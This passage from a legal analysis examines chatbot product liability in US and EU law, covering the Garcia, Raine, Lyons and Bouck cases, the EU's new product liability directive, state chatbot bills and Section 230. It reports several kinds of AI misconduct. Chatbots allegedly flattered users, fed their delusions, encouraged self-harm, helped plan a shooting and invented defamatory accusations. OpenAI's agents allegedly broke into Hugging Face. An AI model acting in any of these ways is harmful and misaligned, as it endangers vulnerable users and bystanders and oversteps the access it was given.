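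A pleading-stage decision settles only whether the law would allow a claim if the alleged facts were true. Garcia had not yet proved that the app was defective, that a safer design would have saved Sewell, or that Google had supplied what she said it had. Other judges do not have to follow Conway's interpretation, and Florida's own appeals courts ultimately decide what "product" means in Florida law.

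Most of Garcia's other claims also survived, including negligence. The defendants had argued that they owed Sewell no duty, because Florida normally requires someone to prevent a suicide only if they have custody or control of the person. Conway instead found a duty because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. Garcia could therefore have continued her suit even if the app had not counted as a product. Conway dismissed outright only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

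The defendants asked for permission to file an immediate appeal, and Conway refused in July 2025. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that the companies agreed to settle similar suits by parents in Colorado, New York and Texas. Settling resolved the families' cases sooner than an appeal would have, but it meant that no higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman had warned that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

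### Harm that comes through words

Google has since made the defence's argument in another lawsuit, which Joel Gavalas filed in March 2026 over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. Gavalas alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, drew his son into a series of delusions that ended in suicide (O'Brien, 2026). In May, Google asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), it argued that Gavalas had described his claims as complaints about design when they were really about what the chatbot wrote. Google said courts had consistently rejected such claims, partly to avoid difficult First Amendment questions. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports the related argument that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not a suitable target for product liability.

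A defendant can also argue that nobody designed the sentence that caused the harm. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that a character in ordinary software says a line because a human programmed it. When a generative system picks one word over another, he wrote, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level, why". If the developer can't trace an output to a design choice, a plaintiff will struggle to do so.

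Plaintiffs can avoid the tracing problem by relying on the usual test for a design defect. Under the Third Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The plaintiff has to identify a better design but does not have to explain why the model produced a given sentence.

Age checks are the simplest example. Character A.I. did not confirm its users' ages. Somebody at the company decided how sign-up would work, and sign-up is ordinary software, so the mystery of how a language model chooses words is irrelevant to it. If Garcia's allegations about the warnings at Google are right, the risk that children would become attached to humanlike characters was foreseeable. Her lawyers also argued that age checks and filters are not speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product,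 Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

Specifying an age check that would have helped is harder. The app was rated for ages 12 and over at the time, so a perfect check of that limit would have admitted a 14-year-old. Garcia would have needed to propose a higher limit, or a restricted version for teenagers without sexual content, and show that it would probably have kept Sewell away from the conversations that harmed him. The company could reply that teenagers lie about their birthdays, and that demanding identity documents would reduce adults' privacy. A jury can weigh such arguments, as it does when a carmaker says that a safer part would have been too expensive.

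Human mannerisms are a harder case because they appear in the chatbot's words. A plaintiff could still compare two versions of a model. Even if engineers cannot explain a particular reply, they can run thousands of test conversations and measure how often each version claims to be human or encourages a delusion. This would help show that a safer design existed. It would not prove that the safer version would have answered a particular user differently, or remove the First Amendment objection to regulating what a chatbot says.

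The test also varies by state. Florida does not require proof of an alternative design, and lets a plaintiff argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. California also accepts that argument in suitable cases. In other cases, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. That rule could help the many people now suing OpenAI in California, if ChatGPT counts as a product.

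### The ChatGPT cases in California

On 3 February 2026 a judge coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), JCCP 5431. One of them is *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed by Matthew and Maria Raine after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI supported the coordination, and the Raines' side opposed it. The order paused all challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over. Despite the cases' title, it did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

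Besides bad answers, the plaintiffs who asked for coordination complained about features that they say made users dependent on ChatGPT: a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike expressions of empathy, a tendency to agree with the user, prompts to keep talking, and constant availability. Some of these features are easier than others to separate from the chatbot's words. For example, a company could switch off long-term memory without changing its model, but excessive agreement is a quality of the replies.

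OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", the National Law Review reports. If a court accepted that description, the plaintiffs would lose strict liability and the favourable California rule on design. They could still try to prove that OpenAI was careless, because they also allege negligence, which applies to services. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) therefore goes too far in predicting that the description would decide the litigation.

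A social media case supports this. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said their apps had harmed her as a child. The judge had rejected the strict product liability claims in that group of cases in 2023, so the jurors could hold the companies responsible without deciding whether an app is a product. The verdict is the closest precedent for a chatbot trial, though not an exact one, because social media companies mostly deliver other people's posts and a chatbot writes its own text.

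One family's deaths led to lawsuits in two court systems. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his paranoid beliefs. Her estate's lawsuit is part of the San Francisco proceeding, while his estate sued in federal court in *Lyons v. OpenAI*. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because the two lawsuits overlap. He refused on 13 April 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

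Seeborg's reason shows that a design claim can be specific to one kind of harm. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he thought a design that encouraged violence against others might differ from one that encouraged self-harm. OpenAI might also have known about one risk and not the other, which would affect its duty to warn. Seeborg did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product, so a state judge and a federal judge could give different answers about the same software.

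### Florida and the other states

A Florida case also raises the question. Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in May 2026 on behalf of the estate of Tiru Chabba, who died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions, helped him plan the attack, and had no proper way to alert a human to the danger. Rinkerman notes that the complaint cites OpenAI's own description of ChatGPT as a product to pre-empt the argument that it is a service. That is useful evidence but hardly conclusive, since banks also call their accounts "products".

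Florida's rule on foreseeable bystanders could be important because Chabba was a victim of the gunman, not a ChatGPT user complaining about his own conversations. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. Even if ChatGPT is a product, Joshi must still connect its design to a crime the gunman chose to commit.

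Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming that its products were safe. Whether a chatbot is legally a product matters less for these claims, because a company can mislead customers about a service as easily as about a product. Four more individuals also sued in San Francisco on 14 October, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

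Plaintiffs are also starting to combine product liability claims with claims under newer laws. In *Emma v. Google*, filed on 4 November 2026, a 13-year-old girl's lawyers allege that Gemini helped her plan her suicide and hide her distress from her family. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) lists claims for defective design and failure to warn, as well as a claim under California's new statute on companion chatbots.

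### Plaintiffs who prefer the other label

Some plaintiffs instead describe a chatbot as a professional. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago in March 2026, after a woman who had settled a disability claim used ChatGPT to try to reopen it. The insurer had to respond to many court filings, and alleges that ChatGPT was practising law without a licence. Practising law is a service, so this argument implies that ChatGPT provides a service, whereas Garcia argued that a chatbot is a product.

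The parents of a woman with epilepsy have made a similar claim about medicine. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping their daughter alive. Comparing ChatGPT to a doctor could help their case, because a doctor who gives a patient a dosage plan owes that patient professional care, whereas *Winter* protected a publisher that had passed on general information to any reader. But legislators wrote the licensing laws for human practitioners, so a court would first have to decide whether software, or the company that runs it, can "practise" medicine.

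## Legislatures that wrote software and chatbots into product liability

Judge Conway's decision to let Megan Garcia's product claims go ahead in Florida did not bind other courts. A legislature can settle whether software is a product for every court that applies its law by rewriting the definition of "product". The European Union has extended its definition to all software, under rules that apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. In the United States, members of Congress and several state legislatures have proposed similar changes.

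### Movables, electricity and horseradish

Strict liability for products spread across Europe through the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), which each member state had to write into its own national law. Article 2 defined "product" as "all movables" except game and unprocessed farm produce, and a separate sentence added that the word "includes electricity". In European legal systems, a movable is roughly any property other than land and buildings.

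It was unclear whether software counted as a product. A program sold on a disc came with a movable object, and a program inside a car was part of one, but a program running on a company's own computers came with nothing the user could hold. A claimant could argue from the sentence about electricity that the drafters had not insisted on tangible things, while a software company could reply that electricity was the one intangible thing they had wanted to include. Lawmakers amended the definition in 1999, but only to add farm produce and game, as the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows.

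Victims of chatbots faced another difficulty because the harm often comes through advice. *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2021) summarises the leading case. An Austrian newspaper published a herbal expert's column that recommended applying grated horseradish for two to five hours to treat rheumatic pain. The correct time was two to five minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours, until a toxic skin reaction caused severe pain. She sued the publisher and lost twice, and Austria's Supreme Court then asked the EU court whether the newspaper was a defective product.

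The court held that the advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. It treated the advice as a service and the newspaper as only the medium. A product's defect has to lie in its own characteristics, and the advice concerned neither the newspaper's presentation nor its use. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault. The result resembles the American decision about the mushroom encyclopedia, although the EU court relied on the difference between products and services rather than on free speech.

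The court added that liability for services should have its own legislation. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed such legislation in 1990, but it never passed.

### Software becomes a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive. Article 4 still defines a product as "all movables" but now includes software, so it changes the definition rather than adding a duty. The recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of the directive, acknowledge that new technology had made the meaning of "product" uncertain. They also count software as a product whether it is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied through a "software-as-a-service model". OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as "a software-based service" would therefore not help the company much in Europe.

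An AI developer that supplies software in the course of business counts as a manufacturer, even if it charges nothing. The directive exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's open-source model into a commercial chatbot, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the model's defects. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a claimant can also claim compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

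However, lawmakers kept a version of the *Krone* distinction. Under recital 13, information is not a product, and the directive does not cover the content of media files or e-books. A chatbot company could argue that a chatbot's answer about horseradish is information, just as a herbalist's would be.

The claimant seems to have the better argument. In *Krone* a person wrote the advice and the newspaper only printed it. A chatbot composes its answer while it runs, and people use it to answer questions, so a dangerous answer reflects how well the software works. Recital 13 gives software's ability to cause damage "through its execution" as a reason for including it. But recitals guide interpretation and do not override the articles, and neither text mentions chatbot answers. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

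### Products that keep changing

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. According to Recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

Under the 1985 directive, producers could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after they released the product. The new directive removes that defence for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer stays in control for as long as it can supply updates, so a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers could hardly ever use the defence.

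A notice that the chatbot may make mistakes would not be enough either. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and companies must allow for foreseeable behaviour, including that of children. But claimants can't prove a defect just by pointing to a safer model that came out later. This rule could matter a great deal to AI companies because they replace their models so often.

They also keep the *development risk defence*. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control could not have revealed the defect. If test conversations would have revealed that a model encourages delusions, the defence should fail, even if nobody can fully explain how the model works.

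Member states can depart from this defence within limits. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Finland's draft law omits it, while Germany's and most other published drafts keep it.

### Which harms count, and how to prove them

Article 6 covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, but not property used exclusively for work or data used for work. It drops the old minimum of 500 ECU, the euro's predecessor, for property damage. Personal injury now expressly includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The recitals limit this to certified damage that affects a person's general state of health and could require treatment, so a user who was merely upset by a chatbot conversation has no claim.

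The directive does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. Somebody who loses their savings by following a chatbot's advice, or is denied a job because of biased hiring software, must claim under another law. So must a company, because the directive compensates only individuals.

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 9 lets a claimant with a plausible case obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, with protection for trade secrets. The court can require the defendant to present this evidence in a form that people can easily understand. This disclosure is routine in American lawsuits but a significant change in parts of Europe. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond Belgium's existing rules.

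Article 10 then requires courts to presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

Once a claimant proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. One example of such difficulty in the recitals is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. A family that cannot trace a chatbot's sentence to a particular design choice could use this rule, though the company may try to rebut the presumption.

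European businesses dislike the vagueness of these rules. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, the European Justice Forum, a business group in Brussels, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. Business leaders and lawyers at a meeting in March 2026 warned that countries would apply the directive differently. There is some evidence for this, as Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", although the directive generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

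### The cut-off date

The Commission proposed the directive on 28 September 2022, to apply 12 months after it entered into force (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, 2022). The final version allowed 24 months.

The directive also left a one-day gap. Its new rules covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", and the old rules continued for products placed on the market before that date, so neither applied to a product released on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, published in the EU's Official Journal on 7 May 2026, closed the gap by changing the 9 to an 8.

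Most countries left their own legislation late. Reed Smith's count, less than four months before the deadline, was as follows.

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Hungary (December 2025), Lithuania (June 2026), Croatia (July 2026) |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
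| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were aiming to finish in the autumn. The delay matters because an injured person normally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its judges have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. If the wording does not allow this, the injured person may have to seek compensation from the state for its delay.

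### The same wrong answer under old and new rules

Suppose Eszter, who lives in Budapest, asks a chatbot how long to leave horseradish on a sore ankle. It tells her three hours, and she suffers the same reaction as the Austrian reader.

If all this had happened in 2025, she would have to sue under the 1985 rules. She would have to persuade a court that a program on a distant server is a "movable", and then that its advice is not a separate service, as the advice in *Krone* was. Even if she succeeded, she would have to prove the defect and its link to her injury without the new presumptions. She would probably do better to claim that the company was careless.

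Suppose the company launches the chatbot in February 2027 and Eszter is hurt in March. Hungary has adopted the new rules, so the chatbot is a product. The company can still argue that it only supplied information. If that argument fails, Eszter can ask for its records of how the chatbot answered medical questions in testing. If the system is too complex for her to prove a defect, she only has to show that one is likely. Her skin injury clearly counts as damage.

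In the last version, Eszter is also hurt in March 2027, but by a chatbot that the company launched in June 2026. The old rules apply because the cut-off depends on when the product reached the market, not when it caused harm. Eszter and a neighbour could therefore receive the same bad advice on the same day but have different rights, if one used a chatbot launched before the cut-off and the other used one launched after it.

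An update could change that result. Under recitals 39 and 40, a *substantial modification* in effect creates a new product with its own market date, even if the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continuous learning. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk.

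If the company only corrected the chatbot's spelling in January 2027, Eszter would remain under the old rules, but a new feature that gave personal medical advice might bring her under the new ones. The company could reply that it had foreseen the feature in 2026, so under this definition companies have a reason to predict as many changes as possible in their first assessment. Eszter may also need the company's records to find out which version answered her.

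### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. Unlike the product directive, it could have helped a job applicant sue an employer over biased software, for example.

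The Commission announced plans in February 2025 to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the withdrawn proposal on 22 October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". The comparison doesn't illustrate the gap left by the withdrawal, because the new product rules already treat an AI system much like a charger if it injures a person or damages their property.

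Van Sparrentak has a stronger case for a law covering testing and development. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Jahangir reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over harm that occurs before a commercial launch. A manufacturer can avoid liability under the product directive by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. The directive also doesn't compensate companies, so it would not cover Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for the break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026.

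The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. The Act sets rules for companies but does not give injured people a general right to compensation. It may still help them, because breaking one of its mandatory safety requirements could trigger the presumption of a defect. Kokalari led Parliament's work on a package that, according to Stanciuc, cut back the Act and delayed a core part of it. This may leave claimants with fewer violations to cite for now.

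### American bills that would settle the label

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in Congress. The bill would class AI systems in general as products and create a federal right to sue over them. Developers would be liable for defective designs and missing warnings, among other faults. A business that deployed another company's system would face similar liability mainly if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it without Durbin, who is retiring.

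The state bills are narrower in subject, since they concern only chatbots, but harsher on the companies involved.

| Bill | What counts as a chatbot | Who is liable | Defences | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 5044 | An automated system that generates information in a way that simulates conversation | Anyone who creates, distributes or provides it | None listed; reasonable care is no excuse | Introduced 10 February 2026 |
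| Maryland SB 827 and HB 1250 | Generative AI that responds adaptively to users in natural language | Developers and operators | None listed | Senate committee hearing scheduled for 12 March 2026; enactment unconfirmed |
| New Jersey A5607 | Chatbots in general, including those for customer service | Developers, distributors and businesses that provide one | Reasonable care is no excuse | In an Assembly committee as of 17 November 2026 |

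It is unclear whether the Maryland bills became law. One private tracker marks them "chaptered", meaning enacted. As of its 13 March update, the Maryland General Assembly's page for SB 827 listed nothing after the March hearing, but that was too early to confirm or refute the tracker. The bills are best treated as proposals until the state's published laws confirm that they were enacted.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), a short bill, leaves unclear whether a claimant must prove a defect. It deems chatbots products "for the purpose of strict liability as other product liability actions", which suggests that the usual defect requirement applies. But the bill's next paragraph makes a provider liable for "any injury" it causes a user through the chatbot, and does not mention defects. If a user follows a chatbot's sound recipe and burns a hand, a court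 would have to decide whether the absence of a defect matters.

The Illinois bill also defines a "user" as any natural person. Its literal wording includes people who have never opened a chatbot, such as Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after his conversations with ChatGPT. The Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection and Product Liability* (2026) limits the term to people who interact directly with a chatbot, and its duty to prevent harm protects only them. But a separate clause lets "an individual" sue over a defect, so a bystander might still have a claim.

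Maryland's bill would add duties such as hourly reminders that the chatbot is not human and monthly safety tests. People could seek punitive damages of up to three times their losses for knowing violations. State and local governments would have to follow the requirements for their own chatbots, but would be exempt from the section on penalties and product liability. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Consumer Protection and Product Liability* (2026) estimates that enforcement would cost the state about $523,000 in the first financial year, mostly for five new staff. Prince George's County expected to spend several hundred thousand dollars a year on compliance.

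On 5 October 2026, New Jersey Assembly members introduced A5607, which would treat AI chatbots as products. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says in *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* that the bill derives from a model bill by EPIC and two other advocacy groups. A5607 cleared its first committee on 19 October with five votes in favour (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). EPIC told the committee that chatbots were almost entirely unregulated and had contributed to suicides, violence and scams. Kara Williams, EPIC's counsel, praised the bill's "robust liability framework".

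One objection to this framework is that it reaches too far down the supply chain. A bakery that adds a bought-in chatbot to its website could be liable for an injury even if it had taken every reasonable precaution and could not inspect the model. Supporters can answer that ordinary product law often makes shops liable too, and that an injured customer may not know who built the chatbot. But many states let an innocent retailer pass a claim back to the manufacturer, and a chatbot law could do the same. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct but, unlike this framework, would excuse companies that had made reasonable efforts.

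Ross Barnes, who runs an AI consulting firm in Britain, told Giella that treating chatbots as products was the right instinct. He expects companies to build to the strictest state's standard "rather than run fifty versions". He also warned legislators against writing laws that fit only today's technology, and said the rules should focus on how businesses deploy and supervise chatbots.

None of these bills could settle whether a chatbot's words are protected speech, because a statute cannot override the First Amendment. A company sued under the Illinois bill could make the constitutional argument Character Technologies made in Florida, and a judge could no longer avoid ruling on it by deciding that the chatbot was not a product.

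## Platform immunity and text written by the platform's own AI

A company sued over its chatbot's words might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops US courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. For thirty years it has protected websites from claims over their users' posts, reviews and adverts. An AI company can use it only if a chatbot's answer counts as somebody else's information, and judges have so far shown little support for that idea.

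### From a message board to a statute

In 1994 an anonymous user of the online service Prodigy accused a brokerage firm, Stratton Oakmont, of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for libel. In May 1995 a New York judge ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that the service had published the accusation, largely because it screened its message boards for offensive material. In 1991 another judge had compared CompuServe, a rival that did not screen, to a bookshop. Removing some offensive posts could therefore expose a service to liability for the ones it missed, so it was safer to remove none.

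Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, responded with a bill in 1995. *Section 230* (2019), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explains that the bill became part of the Telecommunications Act. President Clinton signed the Act in February 1996.

### What a defendant has to show

A company that relies on Section 230 must establish three things:

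- It provides or uses an "interactive computer service", a term that covers almost any website or app.
- The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information.
- The information came from "another information content provider".

AI companies struggle to meet the last requirement. Section 230, codified as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. A company and a user can both be responsible for the same text, so showing that the user helped create it isn't enough. The defence also doesn't cover some claims, including federal criminal charges and intellectual property claims.

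Congress did not define "creation" or "development". A loose reading of "development" could include choosing a typeface for somebody's post, which would make the defence almost worthless. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, read the term more narrowly, holding that a site develops unlawful content only when it "contributes materially" to what is allegedly illegal about it.

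Roommates.com matched people who wanted to share a home. It made them choose their sex and sexual orientation from menus, and say whether they had children, before they could use the site. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content that these menus produced. But it protected the site from liability for whatever users wrote in an open comment box, even if it was discriminatory. The court also said that a website that corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps its protection, but one that deletes the "not" from "he did not steal the artwork" loses it, because the deletion creates the libel.

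### One accusation, published four ways

Suppose a customer falsely writes on a neighbourhood website that Dana Price, a roofer, took a deposit and never came back. Price can sue the customer, but Section 230 protects the website, even if she has asked it to remove the post. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes a 2025 California case in which a website won despite refusing to take down an accusation after the user who wrote it had agreed to its removal.

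If the website's software puts the post at the top of everyone's page, more people read it, but the software does not make it any more false. The website should therefore keep its protection under *Roommates.com*. In 2024, however, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia treated TikTok's recommendations as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 did not protect.

An AI summary is a harder case. If the website's AI reads forty reviews and writes that "one customer says Price kept a deposit", the company can argue that the customer supplied the falsehood and the AI only shortened it. If the AI writes that "Price defrauds her customers", it has turned one complaint into an accusation of repeated fraud, much like the editor who deleted the "not".

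Courts have already dealt with people who repackage other people's material by hand. In one case from Goldman's roundup, two Missouri state senators reposted a false claim that a man was an illegal immigrant and a gunman, and added their own captions. The court let false-light claims, which resemble defamation, proceed against both senators. In another case, a federal judge in California treated the data broker LiveRamp as a content provider for the profiles it compiled about people. These rulings suggest that a company can be held responsible for the words it adds, and perhaps for a whole compilation.

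Finally, someone asks a chatbot whether Price is reliable, and it replies that a court convicted her of theft in 2019. No website has reported such a conviction. The person who asked supplied only a name and a question, so there is no obvious "other" provider of the accusation.

### Adverts that Meta's AI helped to write

The most detailed ruling on generative AI came in *Bouck v. Meta*, from Judge Richard Seeborg, who is also hearing *Lyons v. OpenAI*. The plaintiffs had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after fraudsters talked up its price and sold their own shares. Adverts on Facebook and Instagram drew the plaintiffs into the scheme. One advert appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, promoting a free trading group with daily returns of 30% to 40%.

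Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, describes three tools that Meta offered advertisers. One chose the layout and placement of an advert. Another combined the advertiser's own images, text and audio in new ways. The third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to write text and make images. A Reuters journalist had requested an advert from it that asked people whether they wanted to make 10% a week. The tool produced that advert and several others, including one that offered "steady weekly income with our proven system", a phrase the journalist had not supplied.

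Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the fraudsters had provided all the false information. On 24 March 2026 Seeborg rejected the Section 230 defence. He reasoned that a service may "structure the information provided by users" but loses its protection if it creates the information itself. He wrote that the fraudsters had inspired the new wording, but that it was "still the creation of Meta".

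This reasoning is strongest for the generated text. Seeborg also relied on *Forrest v. Meta*, where another judge decided in 2024 that improving an advert's appearance was enough to defeat the defence at the pleading stage. That goes further than *Roommates.com* seems to allow, since a better layout makes a fraudulent advert more effective but no more fraudulent. Even for the generated text, the plaintiffs would later have had to show which false statements came from Meta's AI, though at the pleading stage they only had to allege that some did.

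On the same day, Seeborg reached the opposite result in *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about a similar scheme. Those plaintiffs blamed Meta's software for showing the adverts to more people, not for writing them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*, they argued that amplifying an illegal advert amounted to developing its content. Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation" and dismissed the case. *Suddeth* corresponds to the ranked post in the roofer's case, and the other ruling corresponds to the AI-written answer.

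The *Bouck* plaintiffs had defeated Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to make the false statements, but on 11 June Seeborg held that this same argument brought their case within a 1998 federal law. That law bars many investor lawsuits brought under state law over false statements about securities. Another judge dismissed two similar lawsuits in July. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, doubts that the investors will try again under federal securities law, because such claims are hard to plead.

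Similarly, Roommates.com lost its Section 230 defence but won the case in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit decided that the housing discrimination law did not cover people choosing a roommate. A company that loses the defence must answer the claim, but the claim may still fail for other reasons.

Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the March ruling in *Bouck* does not bind other courts and that the Ninth Circuit may never endorse it.

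### Defamation suits that turned on other questions

A chatbot that invents an accusation is the simplest example of the Section 230 problem, but the main defamation cases so far have depended on other issues.

Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. It told him, falsely, that the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost on 19 May 2025. As Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, explains, the judge gave three reasons, none of which involved Section 230:

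- Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors and did not believe the accusation, so the answer did not communicate a defamatory fact to him.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that it was careless to release a system that makes mistakes, but the judge said this would amount to strict liability.
- Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss.

Goldman remarks that if warnings are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind will fail. That probably reads too much into the decision, since Riehl was an unusually sceptical reader.

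Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. It alleged that AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of the claim, even after Wolf River's chief executive said it was false. The company puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and says that none of the pages Google cited contained the accusation, which would make it very hard to identify another content provider as the source.

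Nobody has yet tested that argument. Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in January 2026 because Google had missed a thirty-day deadline. That ruling did not address defamation or Section 230.

In Delaware, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over chatbot answers that accused him of rape and other crimes. The judge refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, on 24 July 2026 (Adams, 2026). Google argued that Starbuck had failed to show damages, publication to other people, or "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement was false or recklessly ignoring whether it was true. Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion and accepted, for the purposes of that motion, that AI output can be defamatory.

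Character Technologies did not raise the defence against Megan Garcia either. Pete Furlong, a researcher who worked on Garcia's side, told Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, that this was "kind of a recognition" that the defence probably does not cover chatbots. The company may also have had a tactical reason, since it was asking the judge to treat its characters' words as protected expression and it would have been awkward to add that the words were somebody else's. Other defendants can still raise the defence.

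### Does a model create text or rearrange it?

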